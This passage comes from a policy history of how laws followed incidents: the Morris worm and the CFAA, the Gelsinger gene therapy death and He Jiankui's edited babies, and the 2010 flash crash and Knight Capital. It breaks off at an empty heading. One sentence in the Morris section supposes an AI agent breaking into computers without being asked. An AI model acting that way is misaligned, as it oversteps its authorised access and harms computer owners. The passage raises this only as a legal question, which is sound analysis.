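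CERT began with a charter based on "a handshake agreement" and had four people working part-time by the end of the first week, according to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of such teams. The first call came on the night of the announcement. CERT could give advice but not orders, and nobody had to report a break-in to it.

Other teams followed slowly. In 1990 CERT and ten others formed an alliance, mostly of US government agencies, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. When the US government announced FIRST in March 1993, it had 21 members, five of them from outside the United States. By September 1996 it had 59, but 42 were still American. Teams from Japan and South Korea joined in 1998, and the first South American teams joined in 2002.

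Slayton and Clarke attribute much of the delay to the problem of trust. A team that shares details of a security flaw needs to know that the recipient will not leak or exploit them. The founders had relied on knowing one another, which became impossible as companies and foreign teams joined. In 1998 they published a standard for what a response team should tell the people it served and how it should communicate with other teams. But the standard gave teams no assurance that strangers would follow it. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members. European teams set up a paid accreditation service in 2000, and Asian teams approved their own scheme in 2004. The two regions signed a cooperation agreement in 2005.

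All of this was voluntary. The first American law that made organisations disclose break-ins was a California statute, which took effect in July 2003 and required them to warn people whose personal data had been exposed. Criminal penalties for intruders therefore came nearly two decades before a duty to report, even though they are the stricter kind of rule.

### The profession divides

Computer scientists disagreed about whether Morris deserved punishment. Spafford reports that many people thought the release was an accident or a failed experiment and wanted no penalty. Some wanted to reward Morris and punish the software vendors and the operators of the infected machines for their sloppy security. The president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional society, called the worm a prank. Others wanted Morris sent to federal prison.

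Spafford warned against overreacting but rejected blaming the victims. Many sites could not repair their own software or afford every update, and he compared holding them responsible to blaming an arson victim for not building her house out of fireproof metal. He also argued that excusing people who said they had meant no harm would encourage more incidents.

Cornell appointed a commission of professors and officials, which reported in April 1989. The university's newspaper summarised its findings (Comer 1989, *a nice summary of the Cornell report*). The commission called Morris's behaviour "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences", and said ignoring them amounted to "reckless disregard". It thought Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely, but found no evidence that he wanted it to multiply out of control. Once it did, he made only minimal efforts to stop it and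 told nobody in a position of responsibility.

The commission rejected the claim that Morris had done a service by exposing weak security, an early form of the argument that accidents are welcome as warnings. It said that the flaws in the operating system were already well known, and that society does not excuse burglars for making people think about locks. It was more sympathetic about his failure to report the flaws he had found. Universities and vendors had no clear rules for reporting flaws, and many people worried that publicising them would help intruders.

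The commission's impression, which it admitted did not come from a proper survey, was that most computer scientists wanted Morris disciplined but did not want his career ruined. According to *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* in the Los Angeles Times, the commission thought the worm was the work of neither a genius nor a criminal. Cornell suspended Morris that May. He later returned to research at MIT and was working there when eWeek published *Who Let The Worms Out?* In that article, a friend still described him as a curious person who had opened a Pandora's box by accident.

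The profession's rules became firmer. In February 1989 the Internet Activities Board, a technical group that dealt with internet standards, declared it unethical to deliberately seek unauthorised access, disrupt the network or waste its resources. Spafford wrote that it no longer mattered whether break-ins had been acceptable fifteen years earlier, because whole businesses now depended on computers. In his view, the norm had to change because break-ins could now harm far more people, as the worm had made clear.

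### *United States v. Morris*

It was not obvious that Morris had broken the law. In June 1989 GAO listed several doubts about using the CFAA against viruses. The Act did not define "access", so it was unclear whether a program that arrived by e-mail, a permitted route, had entered without authorisation. It was also unclear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing people from using it.

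A grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989, almost nine months after the worm, and a jury in Syracuse, New York, convicted him in January 1990. He was the first person convicted by a jury under the Act. Early in 1989, a federal judge in Chicago had already convicted a teenager, Herbert Zinn, under it for breaking into telephone company and military computers, and sentenced him to nine months in custody.

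Morris faced up to five years in prison, and prosecutors asked for time in custody. Judge Howard Munson thought prison did not fit the crime. In May 1990 he sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, and ordered him to pay the costs of his supervision.

Morris appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damaged information or prevented authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. The main dispute was whether "intentionally" applied only to the access, as the government argued, or also to the harm, as Morris argued. On Morris's reading, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to cause the harm.

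The government relied partly on a comma that separated the two phrases. The court did not think punctuation could decide the question and looked at how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 law had used "knowingly" twice, once before the phrase about access and again before the phrase about damage. In 1986 Congress replaced the word with "intentionally" and put it only before the phrase about access. A Senate report explained that the stronger word was meant to protect people who accessed someone else's files by mistake, a concern about how a person got in rather than what happened afterwards.

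Morris had good evidence for his position. The same Senate report described the new offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. He also pointed out that other parts of the Act stated the mental element twice because they required a different one for each phrase. The court found this argument plausible but noted that the 1984 version had repeated the same word. It upheld the conviction in March 1991.

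The court's comparison of the two texts is persuasive, but the case was closer than the result suggests. Courts are supposed to resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and two congressional committees had described this offence as deliberate damage.

The second issue was whether Morris had lacked authorisation. He had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and any user could send e-mail to other machines. He argued that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which this offence did not cover. The court answered that he had used a flaw in the mail program to get into computers where he had no account, rather than using the program to send or read mail. The worm also guessed passwords. The ruling resolved one of GAO's doubts, at least for programs that exploit a flaw.

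Under the ruling, anyone who intentionally broke into a computer was liable for the damage that followed even if they hadn't meant to cause it, which is close to strict liability. Later defendants also admitted breaking in but argued that they had meant no harm. Kerr, a legal scholar, cites Sablan (1996), in which another federal appeals court rejected that defence. The rule is harsh on experimenters such as Morris, who was careless rather than malicious. It is less clear how it would apply to someone whose AI agent broke in without being asked to, because that person may not have intended any access.

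### The amendments of 1994 and 1996

Congress responded more slowly than the courts, and it acted only partly because of the worm. Representative Wally Herger had introduced a bill against computer viruses in July 1988, nearly four months before the worm. In early 1989 the House had two such bills before it, including a new version of Herger's. Both would have let victims sue, but neither became law.

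Congress amended the damage offence in September 1994, almost six years after the worm, as a small part of a large crime bill. The amendment made it a crime to send a harmful program or command to a computer without the owner's permission, even if the sender had not broken in. It also let victims sue. Both changes resemble proposals in the 1989 bills, so the worm probably helped, but the amendment also illustrates Kingdon's point that the proposal is often older than the incident.

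The amendment, which the worm helped to bring about, was more lenient on intent than the Second Circuit had been. It made causing damage a felony only if the sender intended the damage, and a misdemeanour with at most a year in prison if the sender was reckless. If the Cornell commission was right that Morris had been reckless, he would probably have faced only the misdemeanour charge under the amendment.

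He had much less influence on the 1996 amendment. Its supporters were mainly concerned that networks now crossed every border and that older laws written for physical property did not fit stolen information. The amendment replaced "federal interest computer" with "protected computer", which came to cover practically every machine connected to the internet. It also reversed part of the leniency of 1994. The Senate committee argued that intruders should answer for even unintended damage, because otherwise the law would invite people to break in.

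| Version of the damage offence | Mental element for the access or transmission | Mental element for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Knowing access | Knowing |
| 1986, as the Second Circuit read it | Intentional access | None |
| 1994 | Knowing transmission of a program or command | Intent for a felony, recklessness for a misdemeanour |
| 1996, transmission | Knowing transmission of a program or command | Intent (felony) |
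| 1996, break-in | Intentional access | Recklessness for a felony, none for a misdemeanour |

The Second Circuit's rule survived as the mildest of the three offences in the 1996 law and remains in the Act today. Under the 1996 version, a reckless intruder like Morris would again have committed a felony.

### Narrowing the Act

Pressure to narrow the CFAA came from cases that had little to do with accidents. In late 2010 and early 2011, Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, used MIT's network to download millions of academic articles from the digital library JSTOR. Federal prosecutors eventually charged him with 13 felonies, most of them under the CFAA. He died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial. His death caused widespread anger at the prosecutors, and members of Congress introduced "Aaron's Law", which would have made clear that breaking a website's terms of service was not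 a crime under the Act. Despite the anger, the bill never passed.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not "exceeded authorized access", because that phrase covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as checking the news on a work computer.

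*Van Buren* would not have helped Morris, because he had no right to enter most of the machines his worm reached, and the Supreme Court did not consider in that case whether an intruder must intend the damage.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. The policy covers someone who enters a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harming anyone, and uses the results mainly to improve security. It addresses a gap the Cornell commission noticed 33 years earlier, when researchers who found a flaw had no clear rules to follow. But it is only a policy, so a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not stop victims from suing. It would probably not have protected Morris, because although he said he wanted to expose weak security, he hid the worm's origin, made it hard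 to kill and released it on other people's computers without a way to stop it.

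## Gene therapy and gene editing: a death in 1999 and the edited babies of 2018

American gene therapy researchers had to tell NIH immediately when a volunteer died or fell seriously ill. NIH discovered how widely they had ignored this rule only after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in September 1999. Within months the government was inspecting trials across the country and stopping some of them, although the reporting rule had not changed. In 2018, a scientist in China announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies. China's rules already prohibited this but barely punished it. Lawmakers made it a crime just over two years later.

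### Gene therapy and its rules in 1999

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, for instance a working copy of a gene the patient inherited in a broken form. The hard part is getting the gene into the cells, which researchers usually do by loading it into a virus they have disabled so that it cannot multiply.

Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with an immune disorder, became the first patient in a gene therapy trial in September 1990. Amy Patterson, the NIH official in charge of the programme, told the Senate that more than 4,000 people had taken part in 372 registered trials by early 2000 (Patterson, 2000, *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D.*). Nearly nine in ten of those trials were in Phase I, the stage that mainly tests safety. A review for NIH in 1995 had found no definite proof that any of the treatments worked.

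Researchers needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and from an ethics committee at their own institution. If the institution received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, they also had to follow the NIH Guidelines, which by then covered treating patients as well as laboratory work. Until 1997, NIH's advisory committee had voted on whether novel trials could go ahead. From then on it could only hold public discussions of them, sometimes after researchers had already treated patients.

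According to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the Guidelines required researchers to report "any serious adverse event immediately" to NIH, the FDA and local committees. Serious adverse events included deaths, life-threatening reactions and hospital stays, whether or not the treatment had caused them. The FDA's own rule required immediate reports only of serious events that were unexpected and related to the treatment. The FDA also had to keep most of what it learned confidential, while NIH made its reports public.

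### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. The severe form kills many babies. A strict diet and many pills mostly kept Gelsinger well, though he had been in a coma in December 1998.

James Wilson, a leading gene therapy researcher, ran an institute at the University of Pennsylvania that was testing a treatment for the disorder. The trial was meant to find a safe dose, so the volunteers could not expect to benefit. According to *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008), Wilson's team first planned to treat dying newborns, who had the most to gain. It chose adults with mild disease instead, partly because they could consent for themselves and partly because doctors would struggle to tell side effects from the illness in a dying baby.

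The treatment was an adenovirus, a type of virus that causes colds, carrying a working OTC gene. Members of NIH's committee worried about infusing large amounts of it straight into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to put it into the general bloodstream instead. When the FDA approved the trial in 1997, it asked them to switch back to the liver's blood supply, but nobody told the NIH committee.

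Eighteen volunteers each received one infusion, in six groups with rising doses. Gelsinger was the last to be treated. On 13 September 1999 he received about 38 trillion virus particles. His dose per kilogram of body weight, 6 × 10¹¹ particles, was 300 times the lowest group's. About 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced. His organs began to fail, and he died on 17 September.

NIH's advisory committee later concluded that the virus had probably filled all the available receptors in his liver, spread to the rest of his body and set off a severe immune reaction. A woman treated before him with nearly as much virus had only temporary side effects. In *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), the committee suggested that the danger might rise abruptly above a certain dose, and that researchers near that point should perhaps raise doses by equal amounts rather than by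 multiples.

### What the FDA alleged

In a letter to Wilson, the FDA (2002) accused him of repeatedly and deliberately breaking federal rules. The trial's plan required the team to halt the study if any volunteer had a Grade III (severe) or worse reaction. According to the FDA, the team continued after two volunteers developed Grade III liver problems. Wilson had also agreed to treat men only as the third member of each group, because their condition might be more fragile, but the team treated a man second in the last group. That man must have been Gelsinger, who had replaced a volunteer who dropped out. His ammonia level was also too high for the trial.

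The FDA also alleged that Wilson had misled the university's ethics committee. On 9 August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson wrote to the committee that "all participants have remained well". The FDA said several had already suffered severe reactions. The consent form did not mention that monkeys given related viruses had developed a dangerous clotting disorder. Those monkeys had received much larger doses than Gelsinger did, and Steinbrook notes that monkeys given a dose like his had shown only minor liver damage.

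Wilson contested many of the allegations. He said he was the trial's sponsor and had delegated much of the work with volunteers, though he accepted that the consent form should have listed more of the risks. The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death.

Following the plan might not have saved Gelsinger. The team would have had to stop and explain the earlier reactions, but the FDA might then have let it continue. After one severe reaction in the fourth group, the FDA had only told the researchers to treat an extra volunteer at that dose.

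Wilson's financial interests made all of this look worse. He and his family owned 30% of Genovo, a company that paid his institute more than $4 million a year and had rights to market his discoveries. A university committee had examined the arrangement in 1995 and limited his control over the company, but let him keep the shares. According to Steinbrook, the draft minutes of one meeting included a question, left out of the final minutes, about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision.

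### The 652 missing reports

Wilson's team reported Gelsinger's death to NIH immediately, as the Guidelines required. NIH then asked everyone who had used adenoviruses in patients for safety data, and received many late reports.

NIH confirmed that researchers had reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events immediately (BBC News, *Hundreds of gene therapy experiments failed*, 2000). NIH had never seen the other 652 (California Healthline, *GENE THERAPY*). In March 2000, it raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970 (California Healthline, *HUMAN TRIALS*). LeRoy Walters, a former chairman of NIH's committee, told the FDA's magazine that researchers had properly reported 35 to 37 of those (Thompson, 2000). On either count, researchers had followed the reporting rule for fewer than 6% of events.

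Many volunteers were already dying of cancer, and Patterson told senators that most of the events came from the underlying disease, other drugs or known effects such as fever. The number therefore does not mean that gene therapy had secretly harmed hundreds of people. In one Boston study, three of the first six patients died, but the lead researcher attributed the deaths mostly to causes other than the gene therapy.

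Researchers had reported the events to the FDA. In *Statement by William F. Raub, Ph.D.* (Raub, 2000), a senior health official told the Senate that a joint review by the FDA and NIH had found these reports complete and on time. This is the best point in the researchers' defence, and it helps explain their behaviour. They obeyed the FDA, which could stop a trial and kept its files confidential, and neglected NIH, which published what it received. Some companies and scientists had even labelled their reports to NIH as trade secrets.

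Confidential reports to the FDA were not a full substitute, because other researchers using the same virus and people deciding whether to volunteer could not learn from them. Because so many reports were late and failed to explain the cause of death, nobody could be sure that Gelsinger was the first person to die from gene therapy.

### Penalties and new rules

| Date | Response | Time since the death |
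|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1999 | The FDA and NIH announce that the FDA will pass reports of adverse events to NIH | 7 weeks |
| 21 January 2000 | The FDA suspends all gene therapy trials at Wilson's institute | 18 weeks |
| March 2000 | The government requires sponsors to give the FDA a plan for monitoring each trial | 6 months |
| October 2000 | NIH changes its Guidelines so that its committee's review comes before researchers enrol anyone | 13 months |
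| March 2004 | The two agencies open a shared database of trials and adverse events | 4½ years |
| 9 February 2005 | The Justice Department settles with two institutions and three researchers | Almost 5½ years |

The January suspension followed a two-month investigation, and the FDA said similar failings might endanger patients in the institute's other trials (The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Govt suspends U gene therapy research* (2000)). In May the university ended all human trials at the institute. The FDA began random inspections of 70 trials around the country. The Clinton administration asked Congress to let the FDA fine researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million for repeated violations.

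Gelsinger's father, Paul, at first defended the doctors. He changed his mind at a public meeting of NIH's committee in December 1999, when he learned that the treatment had never shown any benefit in people. The family sued in September 2000 and settled two months later for an undisclosed sum.

The government's case took far longer to settle. The University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of Wilson's collaborators worked, agreed to pay $514,622. The Justice Department's announcement, reprinted as *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2005), lists the limits on Wilson. For five years he could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial. He had to take training and then work under supervision for three years, on one study at a time, before he could again do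 research on people without restrictions. He also agreed to lecture and write about the lessons of the case. Two colleagues, Mark Batshaw and Steven Raper, accepted milder limits for three years.

None of them admitted wrongdoing. The government had sued under the False Claims Act, a law against deceiving the government to obtain its money, so legally the institutions paid over alleged false statements, not over a death. The sums were small compared with Wilson's share of the deal when another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, which was worth about $13.5 million on paper, although the stock later plunged.

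### Why NIH began to enforce the duty

NIH had sent every researcher a letter about the duty to report adverse events, and it could cut off funding to anyone who ignored that duty, as it had withheld money from Martin Cline for treating patients without approval. But it relied on researchers to report these events, so it couldn't detect the ones they left out. The penalties were also severe for a missing report, since NIH's main options were to restrict a project's funding or to restrict all recombinant DNA research at an institution. Many members of the working group that reviewed the system in 2000 thought NIH had further weakened its own position in 1997, when its committee lost the power to approve trials, because researchers could then conclude that the committee's opinions no longer mattered.

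The death changed this because doctors could not attribute it to Gelsinger's disease. NIH had to find out whether the virus was dangerous, and while gathering the data it discovered that reports were missing. The number of missing reports became public around 1 February 2000. On 2 February, Bill Frist, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee, opened a hearing by declaring that federal oversight of gene therapy "is failing" (BioCentury's *Gene therapy under the gun* (2000)). Under that pressure, NIH wrote to and telephoned every lead researcher who had ever registered a trial, and started visiting institutions.

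The arrangement with the FDA probably mattered more in the long run. Once the FDA began notifying NIH each week of the reports it received, NIH could see which ones researchers had failed to send to NIH. The incident therefore tightened the reporting norm mainly by making violations easier to detect. The rule also became more reasonable as enforcement got tougher. Most of the working group wanted the two agencies to agree on what researchers must report and when, and NIH aligned its requirements with the FDA's in late 2001.

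### Whether the reaction held back gene therapy

According to Live Science's *Science history*, Gelsinger's death stalled the field for a decade. If so, the tighter rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented, because patients with fatal inherited diseases waited longer for treatment.

Gene therapy research slowed at first. An FDA official told Thompson in 2000 that participation in trials was "way down", and several research groups voluntarily suspended studies. That November, Dusty Miller, a gene therapy researcher in Seattle, expected the field to remain hampered, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *For Gelsingers closure is finally at hand* (2000).

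But research continued. The number of trials registered with NIH rose from 372 in February 2000 to about 400 in May, at the height of the scandal, and the FDA had 206 active applications. NIH's committee let trials with adenoviruses continue "with caution". In April 2000 French doctors reported restoring the immune systems of four of the first five babies they treated for a fatal disorder. Bunk's *Gene Therapy Soldiers On* found several treatments about to enter the last stage of testing. By 2005 the field was winning acclaim again (*Penn settles gene therapy lawsuit*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2005).

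The rules are also hard to blame for the delay because it had begun before them. French Anderson, who had led the first trial, said that researchers had realised within a few years that nothing was really working in patients. From 2002, some of the children in the French trial developed leukaemia because the virus had inserted the gene it carried in a dangerous place, and regulators halted similar trials. Even without Gelsinger's death, researchers would have needed safer ways to deliver genes.

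Wilson spent much of his time away from patients looking for viruses that could deliver genes. The FDA approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and one for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that kills infants, in 2019. The second therapy delivers its gene in a virus that Wilson's laboratory discovered. The scandal may plausibly have delayed the field by a year or two, but a delay of a decade probably had more to do with biology.

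NIH later gave up most of its special oversight. In 2016 it limited its committee to reviewing exceptional trials, and in April 2019 it stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials and collecting their adverse event reports, because the FDA already did both. Researchers still need permission from the FDA and approval from local committees. A trial's sponsor must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the treatment may have caused, and within 15 days about other serious and unexpected reactions. NIH's withdrawal left these reports with the FDA, which keeps most of them confidential.

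### He Jiankui and China's criminal law

The kind of gene therapy Gelsinger received is meant to affect only the patient. Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen point, can also be limited to the patient. But editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit the change.

On 26 November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited at the embryo stage to protect them from HIV. A third edited baby followed. None of the three could consent, and nobody knew how the editing would affect their health.

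The experiment caused an international outcry, but a norm against it already existed. The Library of Congress (2018) found that China allowed some research on edited embryos but prohibited using them to create babies. The 2003 ethics guidelines contained no penalties. Under separate rules on assisted reproduction, officials could fine a clinic at most 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), and the criminal code had no offence that clearly fitted. Scientific American reported that Chinese authorities found He Jiankui's team had falsified regulatory paperwork, so the team evidently knew it would not get approval.

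Prosecutors charged He and his two co-defendants with illegal medical practice, because none of them had a licence to work as a doctor. All three pleaded guilty. On 30 December 2019, 13 months after the announcement, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 (Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019)). The fine was a hundred times the maximum for a clinic under the old rules. Zhang Renli received two years in prison, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months.

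The charge depended on the defendants' lack of a licence, so a qualified doctor who did the same thing might have escaped it. China's legislature closed that gap with broad amendments to the criminal law, passed on 26 December 2020 and in force from 1 March 2021 (NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*). Illegally implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal now carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison, according to China Daily. Li, in *The criminal law regulatory logic and future pathways of gene editing technology*, calls the 2018 case a critical turning point and says China had relied on administrative rules and ethical guidelines until then.

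The new offence covers implanting edited embryos but not editing them in a laboratory, so the older rules still govern basic research. In May 2026 a wider regulation on clinical research with new biomedical technologies took effect. According to the bilingual text published by Peking Union Medical College Hospital (2026), the regulation covers work on eggs, sperm and embryos that researchers then implant, and requires laboratory and animal studies before any new technique is used in people.

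## Automated trading: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

Robert Morris and He Jiankui were convicted over things they chose to do, but automated trading software can place millions of orders that no person chose. Before a sudden market crash in May 2010, American regulators had proposed a rule making brokers responsible for blocking bad orders, regardless of intent. They adopted it that November. The first firm penalized under the rule was Knight Capital, a broker that lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 after a botched software update.

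### Orders that nobody chose

In automated trading, people still make the broad decisions, such as when a fund manager decides to sell a large holding or a trading firm chooses a strategy. Software then sets the size, price and timing of each order and sends it to an exchange, where another computer matches it with someone else's order. This can take a few milliseconds or less, so nobody could approve each order individually.

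Two types of program contributed to the crash. Execution algorithms split a large order into many small ones so that it does not reach the market all at once. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and resell very quickly and avoid holding much at any moment. These firms usually make it easier for others to trade, but in many markets they have no duty to keep buying when prices fall.

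Customers normally reach an exchange through a broker. By 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier without any automatic checks, a practice known as "naked access". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, wrote in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) that some of these brokers may simply have trusted their customers' assurances. It calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second could place $720 million of unwanted orders in two minutes, and said smaller trading errors already happened "with some regularity".

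### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Selling E-Minis protected the company against a fall in the price of the shares it owned. Press reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), but the regulators did not name it.

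The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their staffs' findings on 30 September, a date given in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary, which describes the crash roughly as follows:

1. The company's execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
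2. High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts and soon sold them on, which added to the trading volume.
3. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although there were few new buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.
4. Other traders bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
5. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Some shares were left with almost no buyers, and orders to sell them went through at placeholder prices as low as a penny.

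The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value. Two weeks later, the SEC's chair told Congress that shares of Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, had fallen by about 36% during the crash.

At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most prices had recovered. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the plunge. Many of these trades had come from ordinary investors' standing instructions to sell if a price dropped. Because of the 60% cutoff, an investor whose shares had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

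### The dispute about the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, disputed the official account the next day. It said the selling company's orders made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall, and that more than half were filled while prices were rising. CME also defended the orders as legitimate hedging by a large investor.

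Those figures are compatible with the official account, because volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when firms pass the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in that time, enough to account for the whole gap.

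CME had a stronger case when it stressed the state of the market. The value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% before the algorithm started. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

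High-frequency traders also got much of the blame. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared E-Mini trades that day with those of the previous three days and found that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Even combined with slower intermediaries, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The firms therefore seem to have contributed through their usual trading. But the study does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators had relied on an early version of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

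Nearly five years after the crash, the authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it. CFTC (2015) charged him with manipulating E-Mini prices by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. CFTC (2016) announced that he had admitted its allegations and pleaded guilty to criminal charges of spoofing and wire fraud.

Sarao had faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. After he had spent four months in jail, a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to only a year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Regulators never penalised the mutual fund company, although its careless choice of program probably contributed more to the crash than Sarao's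 orders did. Spoofing requires an intent to deceive, and the company had not tried to deceive anyone.

### Which rules came first

| Response | Date | Time since the incident | What existed before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers for single stocks | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks after the flash crash | Circuit breakers for the whole market, and pauses on some exchanges |
| Market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) | 3 November 2010 | 6 months after the flash crash | A full proposal, published that January |
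| Regulation SCI | 19 November 2014 | 27 months after Knight's failure | A voluntary programme, and early work on a binding rule |
| Regulation AT | Proposed in November 2015, withdrawn in June 2020 | More than 3 years from Knight's failure to the proposal | Few direct federal rules for firms trading futures by algorithm |

A circuit breaker is an automatic pause in trading. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger on 6 May because the overall fall was too small. By 8 June NYSE Euronext (2010), which ran the New York Stock Exchange, was already answering public comments on its plan to pause trading in any stock whose price moved by 10% or more. Two days later the SEC approved five-minute pauses for S&P 500 stocks that moved that much within five minutes. Regulators could act this quickly because circuit breakers were familiar, and the five-second pause in E-Minis had just shown that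 they could work.

The flash crash counts as a triggering incident for the market access rule because the SEC cited it as a "striking example" of how fast markets could move, but at most it made the rule easier to adopt. The SEC had proposed the rule more than three months before the crash and afterward adopted it "substantially as proposed." The rule covers securities, so it would not have applied to the sale that the regulators blamed, which was of E-Mini futures contracts.

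### How the market access rule assigns responsibility

Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers. The market access rule also required them to block orders that look erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits before those orders reach an exchange. With narrow exceptions, a broker must run the controls that do this itself, even when the customer owns the software. It must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. *Rule 15c3-5*, the SEC's guide for small firms, explains that this ended naked access.

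On the scale used for the other cases, this rule is a duty of care with penalties, close to negligence, because the controls need only be "reasonably designed" to prevent errors. Whether a broker breaks the rule depends on how good its controls are, not on whether an error occurs. Nobody has to prove that the broker, its customer or a programmer meant to place a particular order. Some proposals for AI agents would likewise make whoever runs an agent responsible for it.

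### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market.

The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

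In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new scheme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but they reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. When orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server, they switched on the old function. The function had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders.

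Senior staff soon saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It first estimated its loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million. The trades gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones, but Knight and its shareholders bore most of the harm. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

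Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### The $12 million penalty

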